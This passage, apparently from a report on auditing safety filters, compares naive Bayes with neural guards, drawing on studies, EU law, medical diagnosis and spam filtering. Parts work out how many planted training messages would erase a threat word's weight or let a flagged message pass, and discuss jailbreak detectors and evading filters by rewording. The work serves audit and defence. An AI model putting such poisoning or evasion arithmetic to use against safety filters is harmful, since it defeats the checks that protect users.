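Attackers may plant texts in the training data, and annotators make mistakes. Cao and Yang cite a case in which mislabeling 3% of the training data made a detector significantly worse. In another, attackers sent emails containing ordinary words to an address set up to collect spam. The filter learned those words as signs of spam and then flagged 60% of legitimate emails.

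With naive Bayes, an auditor can calculate the worst case from the tables. The auditor assumes a number and length of bad records, then puts the most damaging counts into the smoothing formula. Suppose an attacker adds k harmless-looking messages of ten words each, and each contains "detonate" once. The word's ratio becomes

(20 ÷ 2,000) ÷ ((1 + k) ÷ (10,000 + 10k))

The weights for this attack and two others are:

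| Planted messages | "detonate", once in each | "detonate", ten times in each | "school", once in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Ten messages, about 1% of the corpus, can erase the weight of "detonate" if the filter counts every occurrence. Counting each word at most once per text limits the change to the amount shown in the first column. The weight of "school" hardly changes because the word already has 99 harmless occurrences.

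An auditor can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many planted messages would reverse a decision. A message containing only "detonate" and "school" has a threat probability of 0.957. With a threshold at even odds, three planted messages that repeat "detonate" ten times would let it pass. If the filter counted each word only once per message, the attacker would need 19 ten-word messages, each containing both "detonate" and "school".

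Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, solve a related problem in which some entries in the training data are blank. For each class, they compute the lowest possible score by assuming that no blank matches the item being classified, and the highest by assuming that every blank does. If one class's lowest score is above the highest score of every other class, the decision is the same however the blanks are filled in. An auditor could treat doubtful entries as blanks and run this check, which takes about as long as training.

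Bian and colleagues can also quickly find the smallest number of entries an attacker would have to alter to change one decision. Finding the smallest number that would change several decisions at once is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their method takes the labels as given, so it doesn't cover mislabeled texts.

Any such bound depends on how many bad records the auditor assumes, and the tables contain no information about that. Even with an assumed number, logistic regression has no simple formula for the bound. One planted text can shift the weights of many words together, so the auditor has to refit the model for each scenario. A useful bound is even harder to calculate for neural networks, where a few examples may be enough to create a backdoor.

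### Adding counts without pooling texts

Several organizations can build one naive Bayes filter without showing each other their users' messages. They agree on a vocabulary and counting rules, and each counts its own texts. They then add their tables of counts together and apply the smoothing formula to the totals. The resulting filter is the same as one trained on all the texts in one place.

Partners who combine their data have to add the counts, not average the weights. Suppose a gaming platform pools its counts with those of the toy corpus's owner. The platform has 50 threats totalling 500 words, including one "detonate", and 450 harmless messages totalling 4,500 words, including nine. Its data alone would give the word a weight of −0.31. Adding the two partners' counts gives 2.50, while averaging their separate weights gives 2.15. The combined weight may suit neither partner, since players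 often discuss explosions and other people rarely do.

Torrijos, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning of AnDE Classifiers*, combined counts from 5 to 100 simulated organizations on 12 data sets, none of them text collections. The combined models were more accurate than the ones each organization trained on its own data. But Torrijos and colleagues warn that the counts are easy to interpret and may leak private information. If a rare surname appears once in a school's table of threatening messages, the other partners learn that someone with that name was mentioned in a threat or that a threat was signed with it.

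Cryptography can hide each partner's table and reveal only the combined one, but the surname would still be in the combined table. *Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classifier using Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) points out that such methods protect the data during training but not from disclosure through the finished model.

Differential privacy protects the finished table by adding random noise to the counts. It guarantees that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The noise must grow with the number of counts that one record can affect. A ten-word message in the toy corpus affects up to 11 counts, ten for its terms and one for the number of texts in its class. With ε = 1, the value Torrijos and colleagues used, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 16.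 That is almost as large as the count of 19 for "detonate" but small relative to the 399 for "homework". Texts of 1,000 words would need about 90 times as much noise, unless the partners limited how many words they counted from each text.

This protection makes an audit harder because the auditor can't check noisy tables exactly against the data, and needs to see the original counts.

Torrijos and colleagues also tested models in which the organizations keep their counts and share only fitted multipliers, similar to those in Wang and Manning's classifier. These models were more accurate but took ten rounds of exchange instead of one. Torrijos and colleagues consider the multipliers safer to share because they carry little meaning on their own. This is plausible, but it isn't a mathematical guarantee like the one differential privacy provides, and it also makes the multipliers hard for an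 auditor to interpret. Organizations that train an ordinary logistic regression or a neural network together also need repeated exchanges, since each adjustment depends on the ones before it.

### Equally accurate filters that disagree

A neural classifier's decisions may depend on an arbitrary seed, even if an auditor can reproduce the classifier exactly. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned a language model 40 times to detect toxic posts, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model of the same type. They then repeated the experiment with another model, keeping 16 of 20 versions.

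| | 35 versions | 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The figures in the top row depend on the number of versions, since each additional version adds another chance of disagreement. The bottom row is a better guide to the effect of changing the seed once, which would still change about one decision in 12 to 14. Some test texts were deliberately difficult, and the published model was only 58% accurate on one of the four test sets. But even on the set where it was 83% accurate, two versions disagreed on 6.8% of texts.

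The versions disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had judged unanimously. In the first experiment, posts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions about 35% of the time, compared with about 30% for posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues compare the choice of seed to a judge flipping a coin, and argue that it violates procedural justice because no rule explains why one post stays up and another comes down. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in training altered predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

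Naive Bayes has no random seed for a developer to justify, but it still involves arbitrary choices. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) shows that probabilistic classifiers can give the same person different predictions if chance produces a different set of training labels. Suppose an annotator had marked one of the ten-word threats with "detonate" in the toy corpus as harmless. For the message with "detonate", "school" and "homework", the probability of a threat would fall from 53% to 35%, and a filter with a 50% threshold would let it pass. An auditor can find this dependence by changing one label and recalculating, but the decision about the user's message still depends on one annotator's judgment.

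### What no recount reveals

All of these calculations start from the developer's labels. If annotators marked violent song lyrics as threats, the auditor's tables will match the developer's and contain the same mistake. Somebody has to read the examples and judge them again to find it.

Failing to label a kind of harm can be worse than having no examples of it, because the harmful texts may end up in the harmless class. The annotators of the Twitter collection looked for racism and sexism, so the hateful class left out other kinds of hate speech. If the remaining tweets included slurs against disabled people, a naive Bayes filter would count those slurs as signs of a harmless text.

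A badly chosen vocabulary also passes a recount. If the developer left out emoji, they are missing from both the developer's tables and the auditor's. An auditor who has the original texts can count the omitted terms separately, but has to think to do it.

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit of Open-1B does not remove the model's biases. Their claim that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present is too optimistic. Researchers had access to the Twitter collection, but somebody still had to look for the link between football and hate speech.

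## Reading the model or testing its behaviour

An exact recount confirms that a filter came from the stated examples, but the filter may still rely on the wrong evidence or make too many mistakes. Auditors can test any filter for mistakes but can read the weights of only some, so the case for naive Bayes depends partly on how much auditors can learn from the weights beyond what testing shows.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

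Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious consequences call for models that people can understand directly. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often "explain" such a model with a second one, usually a simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one could replace the original. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

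A model that imitates another can also reach the same output from different evidence. American courts use a secret model called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. An explanation of a neural safety filter could make the same mistake by naming a word when the network had responded to the form of the sentence. A naive Bayes ledger avoids this mistake because it is the calculation that produced the score.

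Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate than black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors significantly improved the predictions.

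These examples involve structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, and Rudin makes the claim mainly for such data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images. Text is closer to images, since a word often means little without its neighbors, so the grid and court examples are poor evidence about safety filters. Naive Bayes also only partly meets Rudin's standard. Rudin favors models with few terms because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A text filter may have 100,000 weights, and a reader can understand any one of them without grasping how they work together.

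Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The ban would not affect a neural safety filter that was clearly more accurate than any interpretable one. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For safety filters, this would take almost no effort because naive Bayes trains in seconds, and regulators would learn how much accuracy the black box adds.

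### The case for measuring errors

The opposing view is that auditors should measure a filter's errors on items left out of its training, whatever kind of model it is. The harm to people comes from wrong decisions, and a list of weights doesn't show how many there will be. Testing also lets auditors compare filters that work in completely different ways, and it lets developers keep the inner workings secret.

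Companies that make DNA to order have a screening problem of this kind, because they check each order for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, tested six screening tools for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They assembled 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long, with 499 from disease-related genes of regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from organisms not known to cause disease. Four developers received the fragments without labels, and NIST ran the other two tools itself. Every tool had a recall of at least 95% and an accuracy of at least 97%. The test could compare the tools even though they use different algorithms and databases, some of them proprietary.

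The percentages come from easy cases, because NIST had tried to include only clear ones. Even so, many of the apparent errors were disagreements about definitions. NIST had labeled one fragment as concerning, but a tool passed it on the grounds that it belonged to a gene for ordinary metabolism. Two other fragments had DNA unique to regulated viruses but coded for the same protein segments as unregulated relatives, and the US guidelines don't specify whether to compare DNA or protein. Of the 33 false positives, 17 were fragments of a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives.

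A consortium of DNA companies, tool developers and scientists has since tried to settle the definition. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026), four tools screened 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives and common laboratory material. The tools reached a clear consensus on 80.5% of all sequences, but on only 52.8% of those from the controlled pathogens and toxins. For 4.4% of the total, at least one tool flagged the sequence and at least one cleared it. The consortium then wrote rules for these disputed sequences, supporting each risk assessment with scientific literature. The rules reduced their number by 44.3% for controlled viruses but by only 10.7% overall, leaving about 43,000.

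An error rate depends on someone's definition of an error. If the labels come from agreement among existing tools, a test counts any mistake they all make as correct. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a risk assessment is correct. Text is even harder to label, because the right label may depend on who is asking.

Tests also provide little information about rare failures. If a filter catches all 300 harmful items in a test, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its recall on similar items is above 99%. Recall could be much lower on items that differ from the test set. Test items from the same source as the training data also share its flaws, such as the telltale full stops in Llorente-Saguer's original prompts.

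### What reading revealed about two filters

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a detector to identify successful jailbreaks from a language model's answers, not from users' prompts. It used logistic regression on word counts, with less weight on words that occur in many texts. Its test results varied widely. A detector trained on the answers of one small model had an AUROC of 0.95 on those of a larger model from the same family, and an auditor who saw only this figure would have thought the detector very good.

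Luo and Gowda conclude from the weights, however, that the detector had learned the style of instructions, not harmful intent. None of the 50 terms with the highest weights named a harm, and 16 of them were typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Words such as "unfortunately", "therefore" and "references" counted as signs of a safe answer. This reliance on style also accounts for some of the detector's false positives, including a refusal that offered the user a list of places to get help.

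The detector may have learned these odd terms from its labels. Luo and Gowda labeled the answers with automatic rules, one of which looked for harmful or instruction-like text. Someone reading the weights would notice the terms but would have to check the labeling rules to find the cause. The terms at the top of the list can also mislead. In one test set, only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks contained any of the instructional phrases, so the detector either missed the other 13 or recognized them by terms further down the list.

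A plain word list is easier to read than a table of weights. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of 365 million web documents that developers use to train language models. Its makers dropped every document containing a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this filter and examined the 30 million documents it had removed.

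Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 documents that the filter had removed into groups by vocabulary. Groups with largely sexual content made up only 31% of the sample, and others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets, which may have misclassified some slang as dialect and so exaggerated the gap.

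Someone who saw "sex" on the list could have predicted that the filter would remove medical pages. But nobody could have worked out the 42% from the list alone, because it also depends on which words people use and how often. Dodge and colleagues had to run the filter on real documents, and the same measurement would work on a neural filter if its developer released the filter and the documents. The word list does make the problem easier to fix, since a developer can delete the entries that remove the most harmless text. Dodge and colleagues, however, recommend against filtering web text with such lists at all.

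### Whether visible weights help people notice mistakes

Many people who see a filter's weights will be reviewers deciding single cases with the score in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether visible weights help with this kind of work. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a model that adds up weighted features. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

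The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved away from this price:

| Experiment | People | Conditions | Effect of visible weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | People corrected less |
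| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual apartment | People corrected less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

Seeing the model's weights helped people predict what it would do, but only when it had two features. Even then, they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of an eight-feature model made the worst estimates.

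Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment, and the effect of the warning supports this. Their participants were members of the public doing a short paid task online, and trained threat reviewers might do better. But the ledger for a long message has hundreds of entries, so it could be more distracting.

Transparency also helped in the experiments. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see that the bathroom weight would produce an absurd price. An auditor would use a filter's weights in the same way to find its weak points. The results suggest a different routine for reviewers, who would read the message and record a judgment before opening the ledger. A high share of unseen words could trigger a warning like the one in the fourth experiment.

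### What neural guards offer an auditor

Neural safety classifiers for language models, often called guards, are no longer completely opaque. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built LEG, a guard that classifies a prompt and highlights the words that justify the decision. LEG learned which words to highlight from examples produced by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and also why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions had a false premise. They used its word choices only if it rejected that premise.

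When the largest version of LEG was working on the kind of prompts it had trained on, its highlights matched GPT-4o-mini's choices with an F1 of 66% to 80%, depending on the data set. On other data sets the range was 38% to 77%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which doesn't show that LEG relied on the highlighted words. To check that, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words and had LEG classify the prompts again. The F1 for detecting unsafe prompts fell as follows:

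| Data set for training and testing | Full prompt | Top word hidden | Top three words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88% | 66% | 38% |
| WildGuardMix | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| ToxicChat | 80% | 71% | 57% |

The highlighted words clearly matter, but by different amounts. On WildGuardMix, an F1 of 78% means that LEG still caught at least 63% of the harmful prompts without the three words it ranked most important. The remaining words in those prompts were enough to trigger a flag, so the highlights only partly explained it. Some of the drop in F1 may be legitimate, because a prompt without its most alarming word may no longer be harmful. With naive Bayes, an auditor doesn't need this experiment, since removing a word changes the score by exactly that word's weight.

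Other guards give reasons in sentences. Some write them before each decision, which is slow. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that decides without writing anything, and a separate language model that explains the decision when an auditor asks. The 8-billion-parameter version decides in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a guard of the same size that writes its reasons first. An explanation takes another 245 milliseconds.

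The explaining model sees the conversation and a record of the guard's internal states. A language model that graded the explanations accepted 87.7% of them, and people who checked a sample of 386 agreed with its verdicts 94.8% of the time. But when Liu and colleagues trained an explaining model that saw only the conversation, the grader still accepted 83.75% of its explanations. Most explanations would therefore have been accepted without any information from inside the guard. Liu and colleagues state that useful explanations may not reflect what caused a decision, which is the weakness Rudin warned about, and they give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision.

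Formal verification aims at something stronger, a mathematical proof that a guard flags every text of a certain kind. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried it on three guards that they had trained to detect toxic text. They recorded each guard's last activations, the numbers it computes just before its final step, for 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew boxes around these points, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each activation. The final step multiplies each activation by a weight w, adds a constant b and converts the total with the function σ, as in logistic regression. The lowest total anywhere in a box is therefore

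Σ min(w × l, w × u) + b

If even this total is above the threshold, the guard flags everything in the box. None of the three guards passed the check.

The failures are less informative than they seem. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any box containing them was bound to fail. An ordinary test would have found the same misses. The method can't turn other failing points back into text, so nobody knows whether a real message could produce them. Even a successful proof would cover only the final step, and a new toxic message might produce activations outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

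Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the activations. They calculated from these curves that a guard should flag 90% of toxic texts when built on GPT-2, 80% on Llama 3.1 and 55% on BERT. But the Llama guard caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test, so the curves may have fitted its activations poorly.

The same calculation works on a naive Bayes filter, where it applies to actual words. Suppose "homework" has the lowest weight in the toy vocabulary. The lowest possible score for a two-word message that contains "detonate" is then −2.20 + 4.61 − 3.00, or −0.59. A threshold at even odds is a score of 0, so the auditor has proved, with little work, that this filter also does not flag every such message.

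### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and other companies that store or transmit what users post. Under Article 17, a company that removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user specific reasons. These include the facts behind the decision and whether software detected the post or made the decision. If Meta banned a European user's account as it did the Texan's, it would therefore have to give the user more than the name of a policy. But the company does not have to list the words or features that led a classifier to flag a post.

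Article 15 also requires all but small companies to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official language and pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor would learn little from an accuracy figure alone, because most posts are harmless and a classifier that flagged nothing would still be right about most of them.

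These rules suit social networks better than chatbots, and it is less clear how far they apply to a filter that blocks a request before a language model answers it. They do not apply to a filter on training data, because it does not take down anyone's post.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and it lets that person demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin complained in 2018 that such rules require only an explanation, without making clear whether it must be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation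 of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. An imitation model that relies on different features from the original seems to fall short of that standard.

According to the ruling, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough if the person can't understand it, so a company could not satisfy the court by handing over a table of 100,000 weights. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Naive Bayes shows this directly, for example that a message would have passed without "detonate". But a developer can learn the same thing from a neural filter by deleting the word and running the filter again, so the ruling does not require a readable model. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. The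 ruling is unlikely to help someone whose single request a chatbot has blocked, since the effect is rarely serious enough, though a banned account is a more plausible case.

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to guard against relying on it too much, and the apartment experiments suggest that showing them the weights will not be enough. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

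Content moderation and the filtering of chatbot requests are not on the list, so the high-risk duties do not apply to most safety filters. A separate part of the Act is more relevant to filters on training data. It requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to document how they selected and filtered their data, and regulators can ask for this documentation. None of these laws prohibits neural networks or requires a model that people can read.

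### Public disclosure or disclosure to auditors

Published weights can help people evade a filter. Rudin doubts that this concern generally justifies secrecy, and argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, people improve it by becoming more creditworthy. The argument doesn't apply to safety filters, because rewording a dangerous request can lower its score without making it less dangerous.

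In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise for DNA screening. They want future tools to recognize dangerous proteins by their function, which requires sensitive training data. They recommend that only model developers working in secure institutions see these data. Trusted DNA companies and makers of screening tools would receive the trained models, and everyone else would send sequences to an online service. A DNA company could then screen orders without learning which dangerous variants the model was trained on.

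The arrangement suits neural models better than naive Bayes. A neural network's parameters are hard to interpret, so a company can install it without learning much about its training examples. The weights of a naive Bayes filter on weapons research would reveal more, so the developer would have to run the filter as an online service and withhold the weights even from the companies that use it. Only auditors would see the weights and counts, and they could still read the list and repeat the count. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in C-203/22. A company that objects to revealing a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

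Restricting disclosure to auditors makes the public depend on them to ask the right questions. C4's word list had been public for years, and it was outside researchers who measured its effect on African American English. An official auditor with the same list might have checked only whether it removed pornography. Developers can reduce this dependence by publishing error rates for different dialects, languages and subjects, which would reveal such problems without disclosing the terms. Kezins and colleagues advise treating detailed verification results for a guard in use as sensitive, and an auditor's list of specific misses deserves the same care.

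How much a developer publishes should depend on what the filter is for. A list of swear words contains nothing a reader couldn't guess, so its developer loses little by publishing it. For a filter on weapons research, there is a much stronger case for showing the weights only to auditors.

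## Count-based classifiers in medicine, email and DNA identification

An auditor who reads and tests a filter learns how it behaves at one time and in one place. Three older uses of naive Bayes show what happens later, when other people use the model on other data. Surgeons have used it to diagnose abdominal pain, email users to catch spam, and biologists to identify bacteria from their DNA.

### A diagnosis program in Leeds

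In 1971 a team led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal tested a naive Bayes program on 304 emergency patients with abdominal pain at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The program used symptoms and examination findings instead of words. It chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. The team entered what the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had noted on first seeing the patient, and did not show the program's answer to the doctors in charge. The team used the final diagnosis, which surgeons mostly made by operating, as the correct label.

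| | Program | Most senior doctor on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses among 304 patients | 279 (91.8%) | 242 (79.6%) |
| Cases of appendicitis recognized, out of 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Non-specific pain mistaken for appendicitis, out of 149 | 6 | 27 |

The senior doctors lost even though they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team prepared its counts by checking whether different doctors recorded each finding in the same way, dropping the findings on which they differed too much, and defining the rest precisely. When the team replaced the counted probabilities with doctors' own estimates, the program became significantly less accurate. This is a good argument for counting the terms in a safety filter's examples instead of asking experts how suspicious each term is.

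### What the computer contributed

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later study of the program with 16,737 patients at eight British centers. The study compared a period before the program arrived with a period in which doctors could use it. The accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

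The program was much less accurate than in Leeds, giving the right diagnosis in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. That figure leaves out patients whose diagnosis seemed too obvious to need a computer, but including them would have raised it only to a little over 70%. Surgical teams reached 74.2% after tests and consultation. So the doctors improved a great deal with the help of a program that was not especially accurate.

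Part of the explanation is that doctors committed themselves more often. Before the trial, the first doctor made no diagnosis in 14% of cases, and Adams and colleagues counted each of these as an error. During the trial the share was 2%. Doctors also had to fill in a structured form, which reminded them what to ask and examine. In four of the centers, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to separate the effects:

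| Support | Accuracy of first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None (earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback on past diagnoses | 68% or more on average in every hospital |

The form alone accounts for 11 percentage points and the computer for about 8 more. Adams and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that the two contributed about equally. But Sutton (1989), reviewing the field in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, judged the program less accurate than clinicians and attributed much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback.

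A randomized trial can settle such a question better than a comparison of two periods, because other things may change between the periods. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) found one suitable randomized trial of these tools, with 5,193 patients. Doctors without any tool admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, while doctors in three groups with different combinations of support admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. But the trial found no clear difference in burst appendices or unnecessary operations, the outcomes that had improved so much in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues also calculated that a paper checklist would probably be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer, although that range depends heavily on their assumptions.

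A company that introduces a safety filter usually also introduces written definitions of harm and training for its reviewers. If the reviewers then make fewer mistakes, the filter may account for only part of the improvement. The company could test this by giving some reviewers the definitions without the filter's scores.

### Counts from another hospital

*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was accurate in 48% to 59% of cases, and an amended version was accurate in 56% to 62%. The hospitals' clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

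The same pattern appears across the 32 accuracy studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, which include tools built by other methods. They compared the tools by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a tool flags a patient with the disease divided by the odds that it flags one without it. The ratio was 8.2 times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it on new patients elsewhere. For example, a tool with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% where it was developed has a ratio of 36. Elsewhere the ratio would be about 4.4, and if the false positive rate stayed at 10%, recall would be 33%. The 8.2 estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 14.7, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Developers who tested their own tools also reported better results than independent evaluators did.

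Hasman gives two reasons why the Leeds program was less accurate at other hospitals. One is that family doctors send different patients to different hospitals. Liu and colleagues reproduce figures in which 28.1% of patients in a worldwide sample of hospital admissions had appendicitis and 34.0% had non-specific pain, compared with 18.9% and 53.7% of patients admitted through British emergency departments. A program that took its prior odds from the worldwide sample would therefore make appendicitis look more than twice as likely, relative to non-specific pain, as it should in those departments. The developer can easily correct this by changing one constant for each disease.

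The other reason is that doctors in different places mean different things by the same term. Suppose doctors in one hospital write "severe pain" only when a patient can't lie still, while those in another write it whenever a patient asks for a painkiller. The finding would be much weaker evidence of appendicitis in the second hospital, and changing the prior odds wouldn't correct its weight. Hasman warns that using the program can then become dangerous. The solution is to train the doctors to use the terms alike or to count again locally. The eight-center trial did neither fully, since its program compared British patients with 6,000 records from 13 countries. The program may also have been less accurate there because the doctors who supplied the information were more junior than those in Leeds.

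Both problems affect text filters. Their constant is just as easy to change, but changing it doesn't correct for differences in vocabulary, such as those on the gaming platform whose players often discuss explosions.

Counts also go out of date. Across the studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues, the diagnostic odds ratio was about 12% lower with each later year of study. The data don't show why. Better study methods could be part of the reason, but the mix of diseases was also changing. In the 1950s a perforated stomach or duodenal ulcer was the second most common reason for surgery in these patients, and it has since become much rarer.

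Hospitals gave up the program mostly because it was inconvenient to use. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that seven health districts in northwest England introduced it in 1987 and that only two still used it routinely a year later. According to Hasman, a desktop version took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors also tend to feel sure of their diagnoses and see no reason to check them. A text filter has an advantage because its input is already in the computer and nobody has to decide to use the filter.

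### Spam filters and users' corrections

Email filters can keep their counts both local and current because the people who receive the mail can label it. Mehran Sahami and colleagues applied naive Bayes to junk email in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham popularized the method with his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. Graham wanted each user to have a filter based on their own mail, with a button for deleting a message as spam.

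Every correction then adds the message's words to the table of counts where they belong. Suppose that a pharmacist's filter treats "prescription" as a sign of spam. With a vocabulary of 1,000 terms and a smoothing constant of 1, the filter might start from either of these tables:

| | Shared table | Pharmacist's own table |
|---|---|---|
| Words of spam and of legitimate mail | 10,000 each | 1,000 each |
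| "Prescription" in spam | 99 | 9 |
| "Prescription" in legitimate mail | 9 | 0 |
| Weight before corrections | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Ten-word corrections that bring the weight close to zero | 90 | 9 |

The pharmacist's own table adapts ten times as fast because it contains a tenth as much mail. Other users' mail would also keep moving a shared table back toward its old weight. But a user's mistakes change a small table just as quickly, and it has no data on kinds of spam that the user hasn't yet received.

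Filters on requests to a language model can't rely on corrections in this way. People who receive spam want the filter to catch it and will report a miss, but someone who gets an answer to a harmful request has no reason to report it. Users would still complain about wrong blocks, and some of them would want the filter to accept dangerous requests. If every complaint changed the counts, the filter would gradually become more permissive. The operator therefore has to pay people to label a sample of the traffic, including requests that the filter let through.

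Today's large email services still update their filters constantly, but they rely on much more than one table of word counts. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) describes filters at Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook that keep learning from incoming mail. Naive Bayes remains a common method for judging the text of a message. Other filters use hand-written rules, some of which need frequent revision because spammers change their tactics. Google's system also uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, so it can treat a message as suspicious because of its links as well as its words.

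Tang and Li cite a figure that Google's filters catch 99.9% of spam. That figure doesn't show how much legitimate mail ends up in the spam folder or how much naive Bayes contributes. They also describe a comparison on four collections of emails and text messages, in which fine-tuned language models consistently did better than naive Bayes and other traditional methods. One of the language models did well even with few labeled examples, which matters when a new kind of spam appears.

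### Naming bacteria from eight-letter sequences

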